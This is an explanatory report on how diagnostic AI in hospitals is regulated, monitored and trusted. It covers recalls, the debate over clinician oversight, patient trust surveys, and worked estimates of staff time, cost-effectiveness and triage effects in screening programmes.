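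The college prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the reference standard. Where those aren't available, it accepts the radiologist's report, although this hides any error the radiologist shared with the software. The college counts bias as a safety concern, but its list of data to collect does not include separate results by age, sex or ethnicity. The guidance excludes LLM tools, and departments are not legally required to follow it. The college says that monitoring needs equipment, expertise and funding.

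| | Developer | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from August 2028 | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it | Appoint competent overseers, monitor, keep logs, report incidents | No separate duty under the AI Act |
| United States | Get devices authorised; report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices | May report problems; expected to judge advice from exempt software |
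| United Kingdom | Monitor devices after sale | Keep a software inventory; the college also recommends a named person and regular audits | Encouraged to report incidents |

### What hospitals do

The main national figures on testing come from the United States. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. About 40% of all US hospitals therefore used predictive models they had tested locally for accuracy, and 29% used models they had tested for bias.

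Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. Patients at poorer, independent hospitals may therefore be the least protected, and they may also differ most from the patients on whom developers tested the models. Of the hospitals that used models, 79% got them from the company that supplied their electronic records.

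These figures are a rough guide to diagnostic AI. The survey covered models that predict a patient's risk of getting worse, and some for scheduling and billing, so a hospital's answers are weak evidence of how it checks its scan-reading software. Hospitals also described their own practice, and one that tested a model once, before installing it, could truthfully report a local evaluation without monitoring the model afterwards. A test for bias may have included too few confirmed cases to detect a gap between patient groups. The answers date from 2023, and hospitals may well test more now.

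Dennstädt and colleagues cite a study for the European Commission in which only 26% of European hospital representatives felt ready for the AI Act. Many worried about the cost and the practical burden. The share of hospitals that could already meet the monitoring duties may be even smaller, because some that feel ready may not have a working system.

### Recalls and incident reports

Recalls show that some AI devices go wrong after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices, or about 6%. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many recalls are corrections, such as software updates, so a recall does not necessarily mean that hospitals had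 to stop using the product.

Recalls reveal product faults much better than they count wrong diagnoses. If a program measures every tumour 5 mm too small, its maker can find the fault and correct it. But a program with 90% sensitivity is expected to miss one bleed in ten, so a single missed bleed doesn't show a fault that the maker could correct.

Errors that a clinician accepted are especially likely to go unreported. If the program misses a bleed and the radiologist agrees that the scan is clear, she signs the report. When the bleed is found, the hospital will probably treat it as her mistake, and the staff who find it may not know that software was involved. In the example of 10,000 head scans, the reviewer left 7 of the program's 10 missed bleeds uncorrected. If the hospital learned of 30% of those 7 and reported one in ten of the cases it learned of, it would file about one report for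 every 50,000 scans. The program and the reviewer would both have missed 35 bleeds in those scans.

False alarms that a clinician accepts leave even less trace, because an unnecessary biopsy with a benign result looks like ordinary caution. Mistaken overrides do not appear in incident reports either, because the device has not failed when a radiologist dismisses a correct alarm.

The Royal College of Radiologists' definition of an incident includes events that almost caused an injury, so a dangerous miss by the program that the radiologist caught in time could count. But a radiologist who catches several a year has little reason to fill in a form for each. The reports also don't include the number of scans the program read. Ten reports could come from 1,000 scans or from 10 million, so hospitals can't use the reports to compare products.

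Counting disagreements between readers and software, as the college recommends, also misses software errors that readers accept. A hospital could trace these errors if it stored the software's output with the final report and checked both whenever a later diagnosis contradicted them.

### The dispute over the "clinician in the loop"

The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before acting on it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) argues that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's answer, the patient may have a needless and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to reassure the patient and justify her decision in writing,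 and she may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

Accepting the false alarm is safer for the doctor, even when it is worse for the patient. Review may therefore remove fewer false alarms in ordinary clinics than in studies where readers face no consequences. Toro-Tobon also argues that the approach depends on the fragile assumption that clinicians already short of time and attention can reliably find errors in complex software. Abulibdeh (2026), in the Lancet viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, goes further and calls such oversight largely symbolic, because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce it to a quick approval.

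A different criticism is that the clinician may make the result worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, though it acknowledges that such tasks do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Toro-Tobon's criticism calls for developers and hospitals to do more of the checking, whereas this one, if it is right, means that some decisions should not go through a clinician at all.

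One argument for keeping the clinician responsible is that the software cannot make a diagnosis on its own. *The 5R's of large language model-assisted diagnosis* notes that a physician still has to examine the patient, summarise the case for the LLM and judge whether its answer fits. If she leaves out an important symptom, the LLM cannot recover it. The article also warns that doctors who leave diagnosis to an LLM may lose the skill to check it. Studies of real cases show that review can work. The Moscow radiologists repeated none of the brain-bleed software's errors, and the London arbitrators dismissed most of the breast-screening program's false alarms.

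Both sides can be right because they are often talking about different tasks. A radiologist is well placed to review cases but cannot monitor the system alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides responsibility in a similar way. Developers would be responsible for the program's intended use, documented limits and updates. Hospitals would be responsible for buying it, testing it locally, training staff and monitoring it, and clinicians would interpret its output for each patient. The article argues that it would be unreasonable to hold an endoscopist responsible for everything when she can't inspect the training data or change an update.

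Liability does not yet clearly follow that division. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* suggests that a physician might be liable as the final decision-maker, a hospital for using an untested tool or failing to train its staff, and a developer for a flawed system. It adds that doctors and courts still need guidance on how to divide the blame. In practice, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the clinician often carries legal risk that the manufacturer disclaims.

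Some critics want to keep clinician review but make it effective. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which sets four conditions for effective oversight. The clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. The EU Act covers all of these except time, though a court could read time into the "necessary support" that hospitals must provide. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds that a hospital should state who reviews the output, when, and with what information, because a review that exists only on paper can satisfy the rules while the software still makes the decision.

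The four conditions come from argument, and nobody has yet compared hospitals that meet them with hospitals that don't. Each can nevertheless be checked against what happens in practice:

- Knowledge is hard to supply when vendors are reluctant to reveal how their programs work. A hospital can still tell readers which cancers or bleeds the program tends to miss, if it has measured them.
- Time depends on the workload. Checks as quick as those in Aberdeen may be enough to dismiss an old, unchanged spot but not to find a cancer that the program has put in the wrong place.
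- Authority exists if clinicians do override the system, as the MASAI radiologists did with most of the highest-scoring women. The endocrinologist in the BMJ example has the same formal authority but pays more for using it.
- The ability to intervene includes being able to work safely without the program. A radiologist who sees that it has failed cannot help much if the department no longer has enough staff to read the scans, or if readers find less disease without the software than they used to, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists.

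## Patient and public trust

Most patients cannot tell whether a diagnosis is right on the day they receive it, and they see little of how a clinician checked the software behind it. They still have to decide whether to take a test, return for the next one or complain. Researchers who study these decisions use the word "trust" for three different things:

- Attitude is what people say, for example that they would be comfortable with AI reading their scan. Surveys and questionnaire scales measure it.
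- Behaviour is what people do, such as accepting an AI-read test, returning for screening, following advice or complaining. Attendance and complaint records measure it best. Experiments with invented cases are a weaker substitute, because the participants have nothing at stake.
- Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves trust, which depends on how often the final diagnosis is right. Patients' answers cannot measure it. It takes a reference standard and the error rates of the software and of the people who check it.

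A woman who dislikes the idea of AI may still attend screening because she has no alternative, while another may happily rely on a program that misses many cancers in women like her.

### Questionnaire scales

People can interpret a single survey question such as "Do you trust AI?" in different ways. A scale combines answers to several related questions. To validate it, researchers check that people answer those questions consistently, and that the total score correlates with the things it should be related to and not with unrelated ones.

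Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, argue that most older questionnaires measure how people see a system's qualities, such as its reliability, and so measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. With their scale, people rate ten statements from 1 to 5 about one piece of advice they have just received. Five statements are about trust, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and five are about distrust. The researchers had an LLM write 60 candidate statements, used software to cut them to 28, and chose the final ten using ratings from ten experts. The short version has four statements.

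The researchers then gave 385 people in the UK a description of someone's symptoms. Each person chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care at home, then read an AI's advice, chose again and filled in the scale. The answers were very consistent (0.94 out of a maximum of 1 for the trust items), but the scale was much worse at predicting what people did. Among the 146 whose first choice differed from the AI's, the correlation between the trust score and switching to the AI's answer was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.49). Trust scores therefore explain roughly 12% (0.35 squared) of the variation in whether these people followed the advice.

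The most widely used general scale of trust in automated systems did worse, at 0.24, and a scale of people's general willingness to trust technology scored 0.07, which could be due to chance. A hospital that wants to know whether patients will follow advice would therefore learn more from a scale about that advice, and more still from watching what patients do. The study counted any switch towards the AI as reliance, whether or not the AI was right, so a high score does not show that the person was wise to follow it.

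Other scales measure related attitudes. *The AI Use in Healthcare Anxiety Scale (AI-HAS) for Adult Patients* describes 18 items that researchers tested on outpatients at a Turkish university hospital, with a separate group of items on anxiety about accuracy. *Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Health-Related Decision-Making*, a Saudi study, used a short general scale of trust in automation alongside questionnaires on patient satisfaction and the relationship with the doctor. Satisfaction is a particularly poor proxy for trust in AI. It was equal in both arms of the Kenyan trial, but the patients there never saw the tool.

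### Recent surveys

Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) commissioned the research company SSRS to poll 1,007 US adults in January. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* covers more than 13,000 patients, who are not a sample of any country's population.

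| What the survey asked | People asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Should a provider tell you if AI is used to analyse medical scans? (Pew) | 1,737 | Yes 81%, no 10%, not sure 9% |
| Should a provider tell you if AI is used to make a diagnosis? (Pew) | 1,737 | Yes 81%, no 10%, not sure 9% |
| Has any provider ever used AI in your care, to the best of your knowledge? (Pew) | 3,488 | Yes 16%, no 37%, not sure 46% |
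| Are you open to AI as part of your care? (Ohio State) | 1,007 | 42%, down from 52% in 2024 |
| Do you trust AI to give accurate information about your diagnosis? (hospital patients) | 13,496 | 43.6% |

The margin of error on Pew's full sample is 1.8 percentage points. According to the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), only half the sample answered the questions about scans and diagnosis, which raises the margin for those questions to about 2.5 points. Only the last question in the table is about accuracy. Someone who wants to be told when AI reads a scan may distrust it, or may think that patients have a right to know.

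White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want their provider to tell them about AI in scans, diagnoses and laboratory results. They were also more likely to say they had little or no say over its use (60%, against 43% of Black, 42% of Asian and 40% of Hispanic adults). Neither result shows which group trusts AI more. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 25% thought a provider had used AI in their care, compared with 11% of those with at most a high school diploma, but nearly half of each group were unsure.

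Among the hospital patients, 45.0% of women and 51.4% of men were confident that AI would improve health care. Women's lower confidence may be partly reasonable, because some chest X-ray programs missed disease more often in women, though researchers sometimes treat such gaps as a communication problem.

The share of Americans open to AI in their care fell while the share who use chatbots rose. In August 2024, 33% told Pew that they had ever used a chatbot, and in June 2026, 51% said they currently used one. Half of those users, or about a quarter of all adults, consult a chatbot about the cause of symptoms. An Ohio State survey found 62% for a similar use, so the two surveys must have worded the question differently or counted different people.

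In a survey described by Medical Economics (2026), people reacted more favourably to a specific AI tool for cervical cancer than to AI for diagnosis in general. A hospital that asks patients only about diagnostic AI in general may therefore underestimate how many would accept its particular program.

### Choosing between hypothetical visits

Asking people to rate AI does not show what they would give up to avoid it. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, had 3,000 US adults imagine that they had a rash and that an AI program would diagnose it from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one from each pair. The researchers varied the features of the visits at random, so they could calculate how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a visit:

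| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
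| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

Ratings of trust followed a similar pattern, except that having an AI as good as a general practitioner mattered more than a clinician's presence. People cared most about accuracy, which is encouraging, but they could weigh it only because the researchers told them how accurate the AI was. Bracic and colleagues point out that patients rarely get this information.

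The description included a clinician but not her role. Her presence mattered about as much as improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to as good as one. A clinic with a poor program could attract about as many extra patients by putting a clinician in the room as by replacing the program. Local certification mattered least, although it is the only kind of certification that can show how the program works on that hospital's own patients.

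In December 2024 and January 2025, the participants chose between hypothetical visits for a condition of moderate risk. People might weigh accuracy and human contact differently if they were being checked for cancer.

### Who gets the blame after an error

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Public Health*) reports two experiments on attitudes after adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care. In the first, 299 people, nearly all from the UK, read about an event involving an AI alone, a physician alone, or both, then rated how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action. The hospital's responsibility averaged 5.80 for the AI alone, 5.10 for the physician with AI and 4.67 for the physician alone. All three differences were statistically significant.

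The second experiment, with 602 people, divided the work between the physician and the AI in three different ways:

| Who did the work | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaining | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI, with a physician in a limited oversight role | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then a physician reviewed its output | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
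| Physician made an independent assessment and took the AI's input into account | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Compared with the AI alone, people blamed the hospital less only when the physician had made her own full assessment. Limited oversight made no difference. Having the physician review the AI's output made no significant difference, but only about 120 people read each version, so the data are compatible with anything from slightly more blame to about half a point less. Even the full assessment did not significantly reduce the likelihood of legal action compared with the AI alone (p = 0.068).

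The results suggest that people do not give a hospital credit for a token check when they are told plainly what it involves. *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*, from Cambridge Judge Business School, suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That would be sound advice for a hospital whose physicians make their own assessments. At other hospitals, it would change how the process is described without reducing errors.

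#### Mock jurors

Most US malpractice cases settle out of court or take years, so researchers use mock jurors, members of the public who judge an invented case. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports an experiment that Bernstein, Bruno and colleagues published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, and in the other he read it both before and after.

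Nearly 75% of those who read the first version decided that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care, compared with 53% of those who read the second, in which he did two readings. The university describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to find against him. The absolute gap is about 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11. The radiologist was wrong in both versions and the patient suffered the same harm, so the participants were judging how carefully he had worked.

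The same team had used the brain-bleed case before. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 56.3% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the 50% fell to one-third when participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of AI-cleared scans that do show the disease.

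The false omission rate can mislead a jury. In the example of 10,000 head scans, the program misses 10 of 100 bleeds and its false omission rate is 0.1%. A program that missed 50 of the 100 would still have a rate of only 0.5%, because bleeds are rare. Jurors who heard either number would probably think the program was excellent, and might conclude that no radiologist could be expected to see a bleed it had missed.

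These verdicts may also affect care. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because if they disagree and are wrong, it will be used against them. Their caution leads to extra scans, tests and anxiety for patients. In the BMJ's example, the endocrinologist who accepts a false alarm is responding to the same pressure.

### Telling patients about AI

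Most Americans want to know when AI is used in their care, but knowing can lower their opinion of the physician. Open Minds' *Public Has Negative Perceptions Of AI Use In Health Care Settings* describes a January 2025 experiment in which 1,276 US adults saw fictitious adverts for physicians, only some of which mentioned AI. People rated the physicians who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, even when the AI was for administrative work. The adverts contained no information about accuracy. A hospital that discloses its use of AI may therefore be trusted less than one that uses the same software without disclosing it.

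People may also behave differently when they think they are dealing with a machine. Cambridge Judge Business School describes an experiment by Reis and colleagues in which participants reported the symptoms of an invented case. Those who believed they were talking to an AI tool rather than a physician gave poorer reports. The effect was moderate for each person, but it could lower the accuracy of a program that relies on patients' own accounts. Developers would miss it if they tested the program only on complete, well-written cases.

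Some people want to be asked before AI is used, not just told about it. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 104 of 146 respondents (71%) wanted the hospital to ask permission before using AI to interpret their child's scans. Asking is only meaningful if the hospital has readers who can interpret scans without AI for families who refuse.

Refusals may be much rarer in practice than such answers suggest. In the Swedish MASAI trial, only about one woman in 600 declined to take part. But these women had already chosen to attend screening, and a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The trial did not measure how many women would accept a report that no radiologist had seen, or how many who disliked AI had stayed at home.

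### Why trust scores cannot stand in for safety

Bracic and colleagues note that patients' trust in clinicians is linked to their perceived empathy, communication and knowledge of the patient, rather than directly to their competence. Kopka and colleagues cite a study in which participants often trusted medical advice from AI more than advice from clinicians, even when the AI was wrong.

A visible human check can raise trust without making the diagnosis safer. A radiologist who opens only the scans that a brain-bleed detection program flags can remove false alarms but cannot catch the bleeds it misses. The hospital could truthfully say that a radiologist reviews the AI's alerts, but patients would be mistaken to take this as protection against a missed bleed. They might feel just as reassured if she approved every output without looking, which would leave all the program's errors in place.

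There is evidence that such weak checks happen. Digital Health Insights reports a July 2026 study in which an AI wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment for a fictitious disease. Doctors were inclined to trust the classification even when the results in front of them contradicted it. Participants in the blame experiments were not impressed by limited oversight, but they knew exactly how limited it was, whereas patients in a clinic usually know only that a doctor was involved or see a doctor's name on the report.

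Trust still matters in its own right, because a test cannot help people who avoid it. Suppose 100 women in an invited population have breast cancer. If 60% of them attend and screening detects 80% of the cancers in those who attend, it finds 48. If greater trust raised attendance to 70%, screening would find 56, whereas raising sensitivity to 90% at the original attendance would find 54. A hospital could reasonably spend money on either, but it would need a reference standard to confirm that sensitivity had improved, while attendance records would be enough to confirm a rise in attendance.

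Researchers could test whether patients' trust follows accuracy by giving them correct and incorrect advice and having them rate their trust on a scale after each piece. In the experiment with radiology residents, early-stage residents trusted wrong risk estimates nearly as much as correct ones. Patients know less medicine than residents, so their trust would probably differ even less between correct and incorrect advice.

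## Workload, cost and who receives care

Hospitals often buy diagnostic AI to save staff time or money. Most published estimates of savings are based on the scans that people no longer have to read, but the software also creates work. When it changes which patients staff see first, some patients may be seen sooner because others wait longer.

### How to count staff time

A full count has four terms:

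Time saved = readings avoided × time per reading − extra arbitrations × time per arbitration − extra recalls × time per recall − hours spent on monitoring and upkeep

False alarms affect the second and third terms, because arbitrators must review each one and clinics must examine any patient whose alarm the arbitrators do not dismiss. Scans that the software cannot process reduce the first term, because people still read them the old way.

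In the MASAI trial, radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI-supported group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. The trial did not measure the time this saved, as Medical Xpress (2023) noted when the interim results came out. The Engineer reported the researchers' estimate that AI saved about five months of one radiologist's time over roughly 40,000 women, based on a radiologist reading about 50 examinations an hour.

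At that speed, the 48,444 readings avoided in the full trial would have taken 969 hours. The AI group had 83 more recalls, and consensus meetings were about equally common in both groups. If each recall takes a radiologist an hour, the extra recalls reduce the saving by only 83 hours, to 886.

Reading speed matters more. The estimate assumes that radiologists read as fast with the AI as without it, but a radiologist who knows that nobody else will look at the mammogram may take longer. If readings in the AI group took 25% longer, the saving in reading time would fall from 44% to 30%. It would disappear only if they took about 79% longer.

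### Arbitration in the NHS study

In the NHS study that used AI as the second reader, the software halved the number of first and second readings, from 91,204 to 45,602. The overall fall was 46% after counting the 4,354 examinations that the software could not process, which would still need two readers each. But arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrates every proposed recall.

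Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading and arrived at a 40% saving in time. Their assumption can be replaced with another:

| | Readings avoided | Extra arbitrations | Time saved if an arbitration takes 5 readings | Time saved if it takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre that arbitrates disagreements | 23,019 | 1,267 | 36% | 22% |
| Centre that arbitrates every recall | 22,583 | 567 | 44% | 37% |
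| Both | 45,602 | 1,834 | 40% | 30% |

The 1,834 extra arbitrations at the two centres combined take as much time as 9,170 readings if each arbitration takes as long as five readings, and 18,340 if it takes as long as ten. The published percentages are the saving as a share of the time for first and second readings alone. If the total also includes the arbitrations that two human readers would have needed anyway and the examinations the software could not process, the saving is 31% under the first assumption and 20% under the second.

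In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) timed readings and consensus discussions in Norway's breast-screening programme. The average reading took 41 seconds. The average discussion took 2 minutes 12 seconds and involved two or three radiologists, so it used about eight times as much staff time as a reading. Assuming a ratio of ten is therefore not extreme. Different staff may also do the arbitration, as Warren and colleagues point out, so a hospital could free up its ordinary readers' time and still run short of arbitrators.

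### Recalls and the rest of the job

Hovda and colleagues also estimated how much of radiologists' work is reading screening mammograms. The 16 Norwegian breast centres had 70.7 full-time radiologist positions in 2024. At a generous one minute per reading, screen reading took 6.5 full-time working years, or 9% of the total. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore save at most 3.3 working years, or 4.5%, and less if readings take closer to the measured 41 seconds.

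Recalls took 6.2 working years, almost as much time as reading, because each one takes a radiologist about an hour. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra recalls would take 4.6 working years, more than the AI saved. By the same figures, the saving would disappear at a recall rate of about 4.9%.

A trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, in which no human read the examinations that the software classed as low-risk, came close to this limit. In ordinary digital mammography, this cut the reading workload by 62%, but the recall rate rose by 1.3, apparently in percentage points. Per 1,000 women, that is about 1,240 fewer readings and 13 more recalls. If a reading takes a minute and a recall takes an hour, the extra recalls would take up 13 of the roughly 21 hours saved.

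Recalls can also fall. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI cut reading workload by 33.5% in Denmark's programme, while recalls dropped by about a fifth.

Using AI as an extra reader does not reduce the amount of reading. The German unit that used it as a third reader discussed 861 more mammograms and recalled 149 more women to find 10 more cancers. Using Hovda and colleagues' estimates of an hour per recall and 12.5 minutes of staff time per discussion, each extra cancer took about 33 hours of radiologists' time. A hospital may well think that worthwhile, but it should not expect to need fewer staff.

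### What monitoring costs

Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, estimate from an NHS pilot that IT, governance and the staff time for introducing and overseeing AI cost £3.89 per screening examination, nearly twice the £2.02 licence fee. A service that screens 25,000 women a year would spend about £97,000 on these items. Because the estimate combines installation and monitoring, it is only a rough guide to what a hospital would pay each year to keep checking the software.

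Audits of missed disease would take more of radiologists' time. In the example of 10,000 head scans, radiologists would have to read about 7,600 of the cleared scans to tell whether the number of missed bleeds had doubled. At 10 minutes a scan, that is about 1,270 hours, or a year's work for one radiologist, based on the Norwegian figure of 180 seven-hour days a year. Auditing 500 of the highest-scoring cleared scans would take 83 hours, or about 12 days, but could detect only much larger changes.

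These costs depend little on a hospital's size, so a small hospital spreads them over fewer scans. Hovda and colleagues add that local testing and quality checks often need radiologists, physicists and IT staff, who are already in short supply.

### Whether AI screening is good value

Economists compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on value for money, uses a threshold of about £20,000 per QALY. Hill and Roadevin simulated the lives of women invited to screening from age 50 under four ways of reading mammograms, with accuracy figures from the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study. The table compares each with two human readers:

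| | QALYs gained per woman | Change in cost per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | – | – | 1,545 |
| One human and AI | 0.00019 | −£31 | 1,506 |
| AI only | 0.00009 | −£160 | 1,535 |
| Two humans and AI | 0.00023 | +£73 | 1,491 |

Hill and Roadevin conclude that AI alone is the best value, with a probability of 100% at a threshold of £20,000 per QALY. But AI alone adds about 47 minutes of full health per woman, worth £1.80 at that threshold, so nearly all of its £161 advantage is money saved. The uncertainty range for health runs from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs to a gain of 0.00094. Even that loss would be valued at only about £15, so AI alone would still rank as the best value if it made women's health slightly worse. Adding AI to two human readers prevented the most deaths but cost about £317,000 per QALY.

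The result depends heavily on the cost of a human reading, which Hill and Roadevin put at £25.11. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, put it at €2.70, based on a radiologist's hourly cost and a rate of 29 women an hour. The British figure allows for staff mix, workload and arbitration, so it must cover far more than reading time. If a hospital saved only the Swedish amount by replacing one reader, the saving would not cover the AI, which costs £5.91 per examination including oversight.

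Lyth and colleagues estimated that, with AI, 1,000 women would need 11,810 fewer human readings over a lifetime of screening. This would save €20,703, slightly less than the €20,840 cost of the AI licence. They still estimated an overall saving of €59,320, because their model predicts lower spending on cancer treatment.

That prediction is doubtful. Lyth and colleagues assumed that AI finds no cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so every extra cancer found at screening means one fewer interval cancer. In their model, AI roughly halves the rate of interval cancers, but MASAI's confidence interval later ruled out a fall of more than 35%. Lyth and colleagues predict a health gain of 0.0108 QALYs per woman, more than 50 times the British estimate for one human and AI. Some of the gap comes from longer and more frequent screening in Sweden, but much of it probably comes from the assumption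 about interval cancers.

Hill and Roadevin's model has related weaknesses. They assumed that AI causes no more overdiagnosis than human reading and that its accuracy stays the same over time. They also took the licence fee from one product and the accuracy from another, though doubling the cost of AI did not change which option came out best.

### Four cents a patient in Kenya

In the Penda Health trial, Agweyu and colleagues reported that the LLM cost US$0.04 per patient, which is the supplier's charge for the text it processed. The total for the 4,693 patients in the AI group was less than $200. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower with the tool (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25), a saving larger than the model's cost.

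The four-cent figure excludes the officers' time and the cost of building the tool into the clinics' record system, maintaining it, training the officers and having experts review its alerts. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, but Agweyu and colleagues describe consultations with the tool as slightly longer. They acknowledge that the full cost of ownership could change the conclusion. The antibiotic saving comes from an analysis they added after the trial.

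### The argument over replacing readers

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's 11 public hospitals, spoke about replacing radiologists at a panel on 25 March 2026. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, his idea was for AI to read the scans first and radiologists to check only those flagged as abnormal. Katz expected "major savings" and better access to breast screening. Sandra Scott, who heads a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, said it would be "a game-changer".

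Another panellist, David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that when his hospitals' AI clears a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. In MASAI, about 16 in every 10,000 women who were not recalled after AI-supported screening had an interval cancer within two years, although a radiologist had read every mammogram. The Westchester figure may be lower because of shorter follow-up or a different way of counting misses.

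Radiologists objected. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately harm and kill patients. In a talk described in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's idea unrealistic and unhelpful. The union Doctors Council (2026), whose members work in Katz's hospitals, said technology should strengthen physicians' judgement, not replace it. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since hospitals would save on salaries and radiologists would lose work.

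The case for replacing radiologists with AI rests on shortages and some evidence of accuracy, as well as cost. Hill and Roadevin cite a 29% shortfall of radiologists in the UK, which the Royal College of Radiologists expects to reach 39% by 2029. Where nobody is available to read a scan promptly, the alternative to AI is a delay. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, with a range from 0.93 to 1.04.

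MASAI, by contrast, kept at least one radiologist on every mammogram, and one of its researchers, Jessie Gommers, told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing professionals with AI. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads a mammogram, so under Katz's plan nobody would look at a scan that the software wrongly cleared.

A calculation can test Katz's point about access. If one reader finds 80% of cancers and AI alone finds 75%, a hospital that switched to AI would have to screen about 7% more women to find the same number of cancers. It could find more cancers if it spent the savings on additional screening, but it would find fewer if it put them towards its deficit. Reading is also only part of the cost of screening, and the hospital would still have to pay for machines and the staff who take the images.

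According to Semafor, the number of radiologists in the United States has grown since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would soon replace them.

### What triage does to a queue

Triage software saves no reading time. It moves waiting time from some patients to others. Suppose eight patients are in line and each scan takes 10 minutes to read. The fifth patient has a bleed that the AI misses, and the AI flags the three patients behind her:

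| | Wait in order of arrival | Wait with triage |
|---|---|---|
| First four patients | 0, 10, 20 and 30 minutes | 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes |
| Fifth patient, with the missed bleed | 40 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Three flagged patients | 50, 60 and 70 minutes | 0, 10 and 20 minutes |
| Total | 280 minutes | 280 minutes |

The three flagged patients gain 50 minutes each, and the other five lose 30 minutes each. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many of the flags are correct. At 1% prevalence, about 15% of the brain-bleed program's flags are correct, so there is a 61% chance that none of the three flagged patients has a bleed. In an emergency department where two flags in three are correct, on average two of the three flagged patients have a bleed.

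Triage usually works better than this example suggests, because the program flags only about 6% of scans. In a queue of 20, a patient whose bleed it misses would wait about 6 minutes longer on average, while one whose bleed it catches would be seen about 90 minutes sooner. The delay for missed bleeds grows with longer queues and more flags, and newly flagged scans can keep moving ahead of the same patient. A hospital can limit the harm by setting a maximum wait for unflagged scans, and can measure it by recording how long patients with missed bleeds waited.

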